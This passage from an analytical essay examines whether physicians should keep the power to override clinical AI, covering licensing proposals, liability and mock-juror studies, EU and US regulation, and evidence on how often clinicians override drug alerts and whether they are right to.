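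The 75% is a share of studies, not of physicians who are averse to algorithms or of good recommendations that physicians reject. The case for letting the model decide depends on how often physicians reject good recommendations. Physicians also show automation bias, the opposite tendency to accept advice too readily. A physician with this bias will miss the model's errors but override few of its correct recommendations.

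The other reason is deskilling, for which the essay cites a study of endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If physicians lose skill, *c* falls and the gap between them and the model widens even if the model stops improving. The argument is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because a health system that trains and employs physicians on the expectation that they will be worse than the model may make them worse.

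The authors use chess to illustrate where this could lead. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for some years afterwards a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. By 2017, computers alone were better than even the best mixed teams. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out Meehl's exception, in which the human knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. This doesn't happen in chess because both players can see the whole board.

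### Present performance and the 2030 forecast

The essay forecasts only that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". It also says medicine is "rapidly approaching" the point at which AI alone gives the best care at the five tasks, which implies that medicine isn't there yet. The title of a related opinion article, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026), is even more modest.

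Evidence against the claim about today therefore doesn't refute the forecast. Emanuel has used this defence, asking critics whether they really doubt that AI will be far ahead of doctors in four years. But a good forecast for 2030 gives a hospital no reason to remove the override in 2026. Some public statements confuse the forecast with the claim about today. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI* (Landi, 2026) quotes the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., saying that AI can already give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected that such talk diminishes physicians' expertise, according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). Kennedy may be right about general medical knowledge, but that doesn't make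 AI better informed about a particular patient, which is what most of the objections to the essay concern.

### Simulated cases and real patients

John Whyte of the American Medical Association objected that some of the studies the paper cited were simulations, not blinded trials, and that some contradicted its conclusion. He also pointed to research published in February in which most people struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED.

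The objection about simulation matters because in a simulated case someone has already decided which facts are relevant, checked them and written them down. A reader commenting under a post about the essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that this may explain why physicians add so little in these studies, because the case is already true and complete and they have nothing to correct. In Meehl's terms, a written case contains no "broken leg", a fact that the physician can see and the model can't.

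Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco who writes about AI in medicine, made a similar point about an Oxford study in which laypeople used AI to work out a diagnosis. The AI did much worse with them than when researchers gave it the written case. Wachter (2026) published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They answer that the laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms, not their own, and that one turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache. A patient with that headache, they argue, would have called it the worst of their life.

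This is a fair criticism, but it also weakens some of their own evidence, because the actors in the 159 simulated consultations were describing somebody else's symptoms too. Emanuel and Baker-Butler have a better answer in a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and then recommended treatment. Reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations to those of the physicians, who had access to the AI's advice but may not have read it. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes limits in what appears to be the same study. The patients were using virtual urgent care, mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. Abstaining when confidence is low would be a strength in a licensed system, but a comparison that leaves out those cases can't show that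 the AI could have handled them alone.

Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, draws a different lesson from decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Hospitals often measured processes, such as whether a clinician ordered the recommended test, because this was easier than measuring whether patients got better. Some of these processes had little to do with patients' health. The essay's five tasks are also processes. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

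The Kenyan result is a good reason not to assume that better paperwork means better care. But the trial tested clinicians with AI, so it doesn't show that AI alone would have failed. Emanuel could argue that the clinicians wasted the model's good advice. Only a trial with an AI-alone group could settle the question, and Emanuel agrees that such studies are needed. He told Southwick they are scarce because no one has worked out who would approve autonomous AI, who would be liable for it or who would pay.

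### What else a physician does

Wachter accepts more of the essay than most of its critics do. He agrees that AI will often outperform physicians when it has a curated set of facts, that physicians may then hinder it, and that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy cases too. But in his book *A Giant Leap* he predicts that AI-aided physicians will be the best tier of care and AI alone the "economy class", because physicians contribute more than diagnoses and prescriptions, and patients will still value the rest. He compares physicians to a hotel doorman. A consultant who thinks the doorman's job is to open the door will replace him with an automatic door, and the hotel will then discover that he also greeted guests, hailed taxis and watched the street.

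Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They say physicians make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living at home receive drugs that specialists in the care of older people consider inappropriate. These figures show that ordinary care could be much better, but not how many of the errors an AI would have avoided with the same patients, or how many errors physicians would have added by overriding it. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody has a good measure of how often doctors misdiagnose.

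Prasad thinks it is entirely possible that AI will make many decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors will make matters worse by overriding it. He also questions whether the human side of medicine needs a physician. He suggests that an oncologist might spend 5% of the week discussing the end of life, and that a nurse or a palliative-care doctor could do much of that. This is a good answer to part of Wachter's argument, since a hospital could keep these conversations without letting physicians override the AI. Prasad is less impressed by the debate itself, because arguing about what AI will do in future doesn't help anyone decide what to do in clinic tomorrow.

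### Licensing the model

Someone who accepts the essay's argument still needs a way to find out where a model performs better. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) propose a licensing system, somewhat like the one states use for doctors, for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Wachter and Emanuel's co-authorship suggests that they disagree more about how far autonomous AI should go than about whether to allow it.

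In an interview on Penn LDI's page *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Alon Bergman explained how an AI could be licensed, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision, with clinicians reviewing the cases, much as a new doctor does in residency. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for particular tasks in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed, and the AI would have to refer serious cases and those outside its licence to a human. A new federal office, funded by fees from developers,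 would run the system.

The exam is the weakest of these steps because its questions use the kind of curated cases that critics object to. Supervised practice would test the AI on real patients and so provide some of the missing evidence. But it poses a problem for Emanuel, because if physicians are poor judges of when a better model is right, the physicians who review its cases will sometimes mark good decisions as mistakes. Checking the patients' later outcomes would help, but that takes longer.

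The proposed standard is also lower than the one in the JAMA essay. An AI could earn a licence without being better than a good physician, let alone a physician who uses AI. That standard may be high enough for Bergman's rural clinic, where people now wait weeks or drive for hours to see anyone, but it is not high enough to justify taking the override away from a physician who is already there.

Governments have begun to move in this direction. Utah allows AI to prescribe some drugs, and in August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, Axios reported. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes an earlier licensing proposal, made by Eric Bressman and colleagues in November 2025, under which "digital boards" could put a licensed system that does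 harm on probation or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the licence was restricted or the task high-risk, and developers would become liable as the system gained autonomy.

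## The case that the override shifts risk and blame onto physicians

A company whose software gives bad advice can point out that the physician was free to reject it. Bettelheim described an Alabama wrongful-death case about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A physicians' association might well ask for the same clause that protected the company, because it keeps the override with the physician.

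Some vendors' terms put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence, according to KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on psychiatry. It argues that such disclaimers were tolerable when software only scheduled appointments, but no longer are now that software may write a patient's suicide risk assessment. The terms rely on clinicians to catch the mistakes, and critics of the override doubt that they can.

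### Vouching for a system from the outside

Toro-Tobon and colleagues trace the idea of a "clinician in the loop" to engineering. In medicine, it is meant to offer safety without slowing the spread of a potentially transformative technology. Besides catching errors, clinicians must judge what each output of an opaque system means for a particular patient, whose circumstances and values the system may not have taken into account. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this in effect makes clinicians "the final guarantors of the systems' safety".

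Suppose a tool produces 100 outputs during a physician's shift and one of them is wrong. Nothing marks the wrong one, so the physician has to check all 100 to be sure of finding it, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at two minutes each. If the tool improves until only one output in 1,000 is wrong, finding each error takes more than 33 hours of checking. Few hospitals would pay for that, and few physicians could stay alert through it. A physician who checks only the outputs that look odd will miss the errors that look plausible.

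*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review that makes a similar argument, notes that clinicians already make hundreds of decisions a day and that most lack the technical and statistical training to understand how the systems work. The point about training is weaker than it looks. Most physicians couldn't explain how a blood analyser works either, and they use its results safely because the manufacturer, the laboratory and the regulator have established how often it is wrong. Physicians need the same kind of assurance about AI tools, and the complaint is that they are having to supply it themselves.

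Sometimes the physician can't even check the facts behind a recommendation. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment plan that the software based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Bettelheim reports that an AI triage system can also misjudge how serious a case is without the attending doctor knowing. A doctor who doesn't know about the error has no reason to override the system.

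Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues put the criticism more harshly in a Lancet viewpoint of June 2026. According to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a post on a health-information forum, they argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to cursory approvals, a result they call "symbolic rather than substantive". Experiments can measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice, but the criticism doesn't depend on their accepting it every time. If oversight fails often enough to let serious errors through, it is a poor reason to relax other safeguards.

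If clinicians can't vouch for these systems on their own, others have to do more of the checking. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, divides that checking among three levels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or national accreditation laboratories can review a product centrally, a hospital can test it on its own patients, and the clinician can judge whether it suits the particular patient. According to the article, much of the checking is currently left to the clinician.

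In a commentary in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen consider what a clinician would need in order to do a reasonable share of the work. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises their answer as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. The endocrinologist assessing the thyroid nodule has the authority, and can intervene by not ordering the biopsy. But the appointment may be short, and the endocrinologist may not know how often the tool flags harmless cysts. The hospital could work that out by comparing past flags with biopsy results, but no individual physician has enough cases to do so.

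### Why people blame the physician

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin argued in JAMA Health Forum in March 2025 that this pattern of blame arises because people see the physician as controlling how the technology is used, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They also noted that people consistently held physicians more liable than the vendors, the health systems that adopted the AI or the regulators, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

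Whether the shift is undue depends on how much the physician controls. In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist decides whether to order a biopsy. Other people chose the training data, set the threshold for a flag and bought the software, and the hospital may require its use. Each of those choices affects many more patients than the endocrinologist will see, but they happened long before the appointment, and the patient has met only the endocrinologist.

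Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* reports the researchers' prediction that legal liability will depend on whom society considers at fault. Physicians would then have to know exactly when to trust AI and when to override it. One of the researchers, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, calls this an "almost superhuman" burden in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). He compares it to asking pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

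The researchers propose remedies mostly for employers. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* lists training, feedback and internal support that helps physicians learn when to question the software, along with laws that clarify who is responsible. Feedback is the most promising of these, since physicians often never learn whether an override was right. The researchers also warn that the present arrangement could increase burnout and medical errors. This is a reasonable prediction, but the paper was a short argument rather than a study of physicians at work.

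### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested the idea about blame on people who might serve on a jury. In their study, published in NEJM AI in May 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a CT scan. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died. The participants then decided whether to side with the plaintiff or the radiologist.

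The researchers varied what participants read about AI. Some read about a radiologist who worked without it, while others read that an AI system had either also missed the abnormality or flagged it. Two further groups also learned the AI's error rate. The group told that the AI had missed the abnormality learned its *false omission rate*, the share of scans it calls clear that are actually abnormal. The group told that the AI had flagged it learned its *false discovery rate*, the share of its flags that are false alarms. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff, as reported by 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* and by AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from a company that sells radiology AI.

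| What the participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, with a false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with a false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | — |

2 Minute Medicine reports two figures, 63.5% and 65.2%, for the lung-cancer group in which the AI also missed the tumour, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

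Disagreeing with the AI hurt the radiologist's defence more than agreeing with it helped. In the brain-bleed case, when the AI flagged a bleed the radiologist had missed, the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was only about 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A radiologist whose hospital installs such a tool therefore takes on a new legal risk and gains little protection, at least if jurors hear nothing about the tool's accuracy.

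The share of participants siding with the plaintiff fell from a half to about a third when they were told that only 1% of the scans the AI marks as clear contain a bleed. They may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such an accurate system must have been hard to see. Participants were also much more willing to forgive a radiologist who had dismissed one of the AI's flags when they were told that half of those flags are false alarms.

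The second response is more generous than the number justifies. If half of the flags are false alarms, a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a bleed before anyone considers the radiologist's own reading, and that is easily enough to justify a careful second look. The figure helps a radiologist in court by showing that the AI is often wrong, but it doesn't show that dismissing the flag was sensible.

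Real jurors would hear far more than these participants did, including expert witnesses for both sides, and would discuss the case before voting. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose. The differences between groups are better evidence, because everyone who read about the brain bleed judged the same missed bleed and the same injury.

The radiologist was also wrong in every version of the study, so it measures blame for harmful overrides and can't measure credit for corrective ones. A patient who avoids a needless biopsy because a physician overruled the software has no reason to sue and may never know about the override, so courts will mostly see the overrides that went badly.

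### Looking at the scan twice

In a later experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein's team asked whether the order of work matters. The case involved a 50-year-old patient who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a brain bleed much worse, and ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed first. The radiologist saw no bleed, although the AI had flagged one. The patient received t-PA, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

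Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 participants each read one of two versions of a case. In the first, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then examined it once. In the second, the radiologist examined the scan before seeing the AI's result and again after the flag. Nearly 75% of those who read the first version thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the second.

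The radiologist in the second version missed the bleed twice, and the patient was no better off. Participants were evidently judging effort as well as accuracy, which is broadly what the law requires, since negligence is about whether a physician took reasonable care. But a hospital could therefore adopt double reading and see its radiologists lose fewer cases without making patients any safer. The experiment didn't test whether an independent first look also catches more errors. The second reading also takes time, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues say clinicians lack. Even after two readings, slightly more than half of the participants found against the radiologist.

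### Deference and defensive testing

A physician who knows about these results has a reason to follow the software's recommendation, or at least to order another test before rejecting it. Bernstein worries about such *defensive medicine*, in which clinicians order scans and examinations to protect themselves. These tests make the patient anxious, and someone else usually pays most of the bill for them.

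The treatment threshold, *H*/(*H* + *B*), shows how this can change a decision if *H* is now the harm of a needless follow-up scan and *B* the benefit of scanning a patient who has the disease. Suppose the physician also counts *L*, the expected personal loss from a lawsuit if the disease is there and nobody looks. The physician's threshold becomes

*H* / (*H* + *B* + *L*),

which is always lower. If *H* is 1 and *B* is 9, the patient's threshold is 10%. If *L* is 10, the physician's threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Every patient whose risk is between 5% and 10% will then have a scan that benefits the physician more than the patient.

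In the mock-jury results for the brain-bleed case, the flag raised the chance of losing from 56.3% to 72.9%, a factor of about 1.3. If *L* rises in proportion, from 10 to 13, the threshold falls from 5% to 1/23, or about 4.3%. On these invented but plausible numbers, most defensive testing comes from a general fear of lawsuits, and the AI adds only a little. The flag may matter more by making a lawsuit more likely, because it leaves a record that the patient's lawyer can find.

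The participants were jurors, not radiologists, so none of this is evidence of what physicians do. The legal pressure to accept advice has little to do with whether the advice is good, though someone who agrees with Emanuel and colleagues that physicians reject too much good advice might welcome some of it. A radiologist has much more to fear from dismissing a flag that turns out to be right than from following up one that turns out to be wrong, even when most flags are false alarms. The likely result is more testing, but not necessarily more accurate decisions.

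Following the software isn't a complete defence either. At least half the participants sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the abnormality and participants had no information about the AI's error rate. The Johns Hopkins and Texas researchers call the physician's position "no-win" for this reason, though the experiments suggest that physicians are more likely to lose in some situations than in others.

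### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and can disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. High-risk systems probably include many diagnostic tools, decision-support systems and triage algorithms, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*.

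Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the conditions van de Sande and colleagues propose, except that it doesn't mention time, unless "support" includes it. A hospital that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues report that only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready.

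The start date is unclear. Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals to prepare for August 2026. The Act as passed set that date for uses it lists separately, such as emergency triage, but gave AI in medical devices until August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Before relying on the August 2026 date, a hospital would need to check what became of that proposal and which group its software belongs to.

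In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a physician can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software is not a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it wouldn't cover the thyroid tool or the CT software in the mock trials. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 applies the exemption more leniently. It allows some software to give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, whereas earlier guidance had expected a list of options.

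This supports part of Toro-Tobon and colleagues' argument. For exempt software, the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. The legal test is whether a clinician *could* examine the reasons for a recommendation, and a busy clinician may seldom do so. The exemption has some merit, because a program that shows its sources and reasoning is easier to check than one that gives only an answer, and developers now have an incentive to show them. The FDA is also considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, though this wouldn't cover software that isn't a device.

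Other American rules add to what physicians must check. A federal rule against discrimination requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed this requirement when the government proposed it. The objection has some merit, because algorithmic discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many patients, and a physician sees them one at a time. Another federal policy helps by requiring developers of health-record software to give users certain information about the AI in it.

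State medical boards, which license and can discipline physicians, have taken a stricter position than the AMA would like. In 2024 their national federation issued guidance that keeps doctors responsible even when a hospital or other employer supplies the AI, according to *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024).

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Other rules allow a person to reject the software's recommendation, whereas this one requires a person to decide, but only when the decision would go against the patient. That requirement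 is sensible because a wrong denial can harm the patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The rule still depends on reviewers taking the time to read each case rather than signing long lists of denials drafted by software.

### The AMA's proposal for a liability shield

The AMA has argued for several years for limits on physicians' liability for AI, and in October 2026 it published a more specific framework. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses.

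In November the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors it caused. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. An injured patient would bring a claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, instead of a malpractice claim against the physician.

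The proposal is strongest where a hospital requires physicians to use software whose inputs they can't check. Those physicians didn't choose the risk and can do little to reduce it. A developer can correct a faulty model for every hospital that uses it, so making the developer pay for errors gives the party best able to fix them a reason to do so. Disclosing error rates would also help in court, since the mock-jury results suggest that they matter a good deal to jurors.

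How far the shield protects physicians depends on what "as intended" means. Developers of decision support usually intend a clinician to review the output before acting on it. In that case, a physician who accepted a wrong recommendation without properly reviewing it wasn't using the product as intended, and the shield would not apply in many of the cases that worry physicians most. If the law doesn't require proper review, physicians could accept whatever the software recommends at no legal risk, and patients would lose one of the reasons for having a physician involved.

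The shield could also increase the pressure to defer. If the endocrinologist in the earlier example follows a wrong recommendation to biopsy, an AI product has contributed to the injury and the shield may apply. If the endocrinologist overrides a correct recommendation, no AI error contributed to the injury, so the endocrinologist faces an ordinary malpractice claim in front of jurors who may hold the override against them. A physician in doubt would therefore be safer agreeing with the tool. Under a fairer law, both decisions would be judged by whether they were reasonable given what the physician knew and had time to find out.

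The AMA's position is also awkward because it asks that physicians have the final decision and be protected from its consequences. Parsons and Rodman defended the physician's role because a physician answers for the result. The AMA can reply that responsibility should match control, and that physicians would still answer for their own judgement. This reply is good when the error was hidden in the software, but weak when the physician could have found it by reading the chart.

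Patients have the most to lose if legislators adopt only half of the plan. Malpractice lawyers know how to sue physicians, but proving fault inside an opaque model is hard, and the Alabama developer escaped liability through its contract. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do, which would help. But the institutions that would take over the physician's share of responsibility are not offering to take it on. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

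## How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Most of the evidence on overriding comes from drug alerts, because hospitals have used them for decades and the software records how prescribers respond to each one. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies, whose average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians later checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides had been appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

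The type of alert accounts for some of this spread. The table gives the lowest and highest results from individual studies in the review.

| Subject of the alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Drug or dose unsuited to the patient's kidneys | 74–97% | 12–88% |

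Clinicians are usually right to override allergy alerts, largely because so many are irrelevant. A typical example is a warning that appears with every new opioid order because of past itching. In a study covering ten years, only about a tenth of allergy alerts involved both a definite match with the prescribed drug and a potentially life-threatening reaction. But clinicians also overrode about two-thirds of the alerts that warned of anaphylaxis, the most dangerous kind of allergic reaction. Poly and colleagues describe a patient who developed a rash after a prescriber dismissed a warning about the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had tolerated it before.

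Overrides of drug interaction and kidney alerts are more questionable. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts alone and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies.

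### Two hospitals with the same override rate

Suppose two hospitals each show their clinicians 1,000 alerts, and the clinicians at each override 900. At one hospital most of the alerts are useless, while at the other most are sound, meaning that the patient would be better off if the clinician followed them.

| | Mostly useless alerts | Mostly sound alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound alerts shown | 50 | 900 |
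| Overrides of sound alerts | 5 | 805 |
| Overrides of useless alerts | 895 | 95 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 99.4% | 10.6% |

A manager can't tell from a 90% override rate alone whether a hospital's alerts are useless or its clinicians are ignoring good advice. In the first case, the clinicians are careful and the software is bad, so a campaign to make them accept more alerts would harm patients. In the second, the hospital needs to find out why its clinicians ignore the advice.

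The rate becomes more informative once somebody has checked a sample of the alerts. Let *r* be the override rate and *v* the share of alerts that are sound. The useless alerts make up 1 − *v* of the total, so if *r* is larger than that, clinicians must have overridden some sound ones. Overrides of sound alerts therefore make up at least

*r* + *v* − 1

of all alerts. They also can't exceed *v*, since clinicians can't override more sound alerts than they receive. With mostly sound alerts, the minimum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, or 800 of the 1,000 alerts, whatever reasons the clinicians gave. With mostly useless alerts, the maximum is 50.

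The review by Poly and colleagues includes two studies of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians overrode about 60% of drug interaction alerts in both, but reviewers approved of 12% of the overrides in one study and 68% in the other. The alerts, the clinicians or the reviewers may have differed between the studies, and the override rates don't show which.

### Why the rates vary so much

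Researchers don't agree on what counts as an override. Some count only alerts that the clinician actively dismissed, while others count every alert whose advice the clinician didn't follow, even if the clinician never noticed the alert.

A hospital that replaced its pop-ups with passive messages could see its override rate fall even if its clinicians prescribed the same things. This is because ignoring a passive message may not leave a record, as dismissing a pop-up does.

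Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, measured whether clinicians use the system at all, which they must do before they can override it. In 55 studies of voluntary systems, clinicians did so on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have. A physician who opens the advice and rejects it still counts as a user, so this figure is not an acceptance rate, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. About 66% of clinicians used their system at least once, but when researchers counted each opportunity separately, use fell to 26%. Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported use, and Kouri and colleagues suspect that the true figure is lower because researchers may be more willing to publish good results.

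Deciding whether an override was appropriate is harder than counting it. Reviewers generally compare the prescriber's stated reason with guidelines and the patient's record. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons, and studies often accept it, but Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the physicians who gave such reasons had monitored the patient. For example, a patient who takes digoxin for the heart and then starts verapamil can be seriously harmed if nobody checks the digoxin level. Whether that override was appropriate depends on whether someone checks the level days later, and in a hospital that may well be someone other than the prescriber.

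Pairs of reviewers in these studies agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This agreement is evidence that two people can apply the same criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are right. Two studies of dose alerts in intensive care, covering overlapping months in 2016 and 2017, both found override rates above 90%, but reviewers approved of 89% of the overrides in one and 44% in the other.

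Reviewers also depend on what the record contains. If a patient told the physician that she would rather risk a side effect than change drugs, and nobody wrote it down, the override may look like a mistake. In the override reasons that Poly and colleagues collected, patient preference appears under only one type of alert, the type that suggests a substitute from the hospital's or insurer's list of preferred drugs. This evidence therefore contains little about the strongest argument for the physician's final say, which is that patients weigh the same risks differently. Either patient preference rarely leads physicians to override drug alerts, or the systems fail to record it when it does.

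Acceptance also depends on who or what gives the advice. *National Antimicrobial Stewardship Performance and Antimicrobial Use in Saudi Ministry of Health Hospitals* covers programmes in which specialists review other physicians' antibiotic prescriptions. Physicians accepted 93% of the 84,747 recommendations. A specialist who has read the chart probably gives more relevant advice than a fixed rule, and a colleague is harder to ignore than a pop-up. The national target for acceptance is 98%, which makes sense only if almost all the advice is right. If 5% of it were wrong, physicians could reach the target only by accepting at least three-fifths of the wrong recommendations.

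### Evidence of fatigue and harm

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, looked for a better measure in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review stated how it measured fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether clinicians dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate, as one would expect if they had stopped paying attention. In the outpatient study where reviewers approved of only 12% of interaction overrides, clinicians overrode 29% of duplicate-drug alerts, 60% of interaction alerts and 85% of alerts about preferred drugs. They were evidently telling alerts apart, but they underestimated the danger of the interactions. Cutting the number of interaction alerts might therefore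 help less than explaining the danger more clearly, and could leave some dangerous drug pairs with no warning.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. This fits the idea of fatigue better than a single rate does, because fatigue is a decline. The measure still needs testing, and hospitals would have to judge repeatedly whether responses are appropriate, which few do even once.

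Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, every 100 inappropriate overrides were associated with 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events, compared with 2.7 for appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with intensive-care stays that were 2.25 days longer. Some of this difference may have other causes, since the sickest patients take more drugs and stay longer however their physicians respond to alerts. But the difference in drug events is large, and four other studies in the review also found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

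It is much less clear how many patients the alerts help overall. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* compared care with and without these alerts across eight eligible studies up to the end of 2024 and described the effect on patients as unproven. A physician who overrides an interaction alert may be making a mistake about that patient, but is not rejecting a treatment that trials have shown to work.

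### When overriding became harder

Hospitals can respond to inappropriate overrides by making alerts harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the "very, very few" drug interactions known to matter, so an alert about it should have been as well justified as any.

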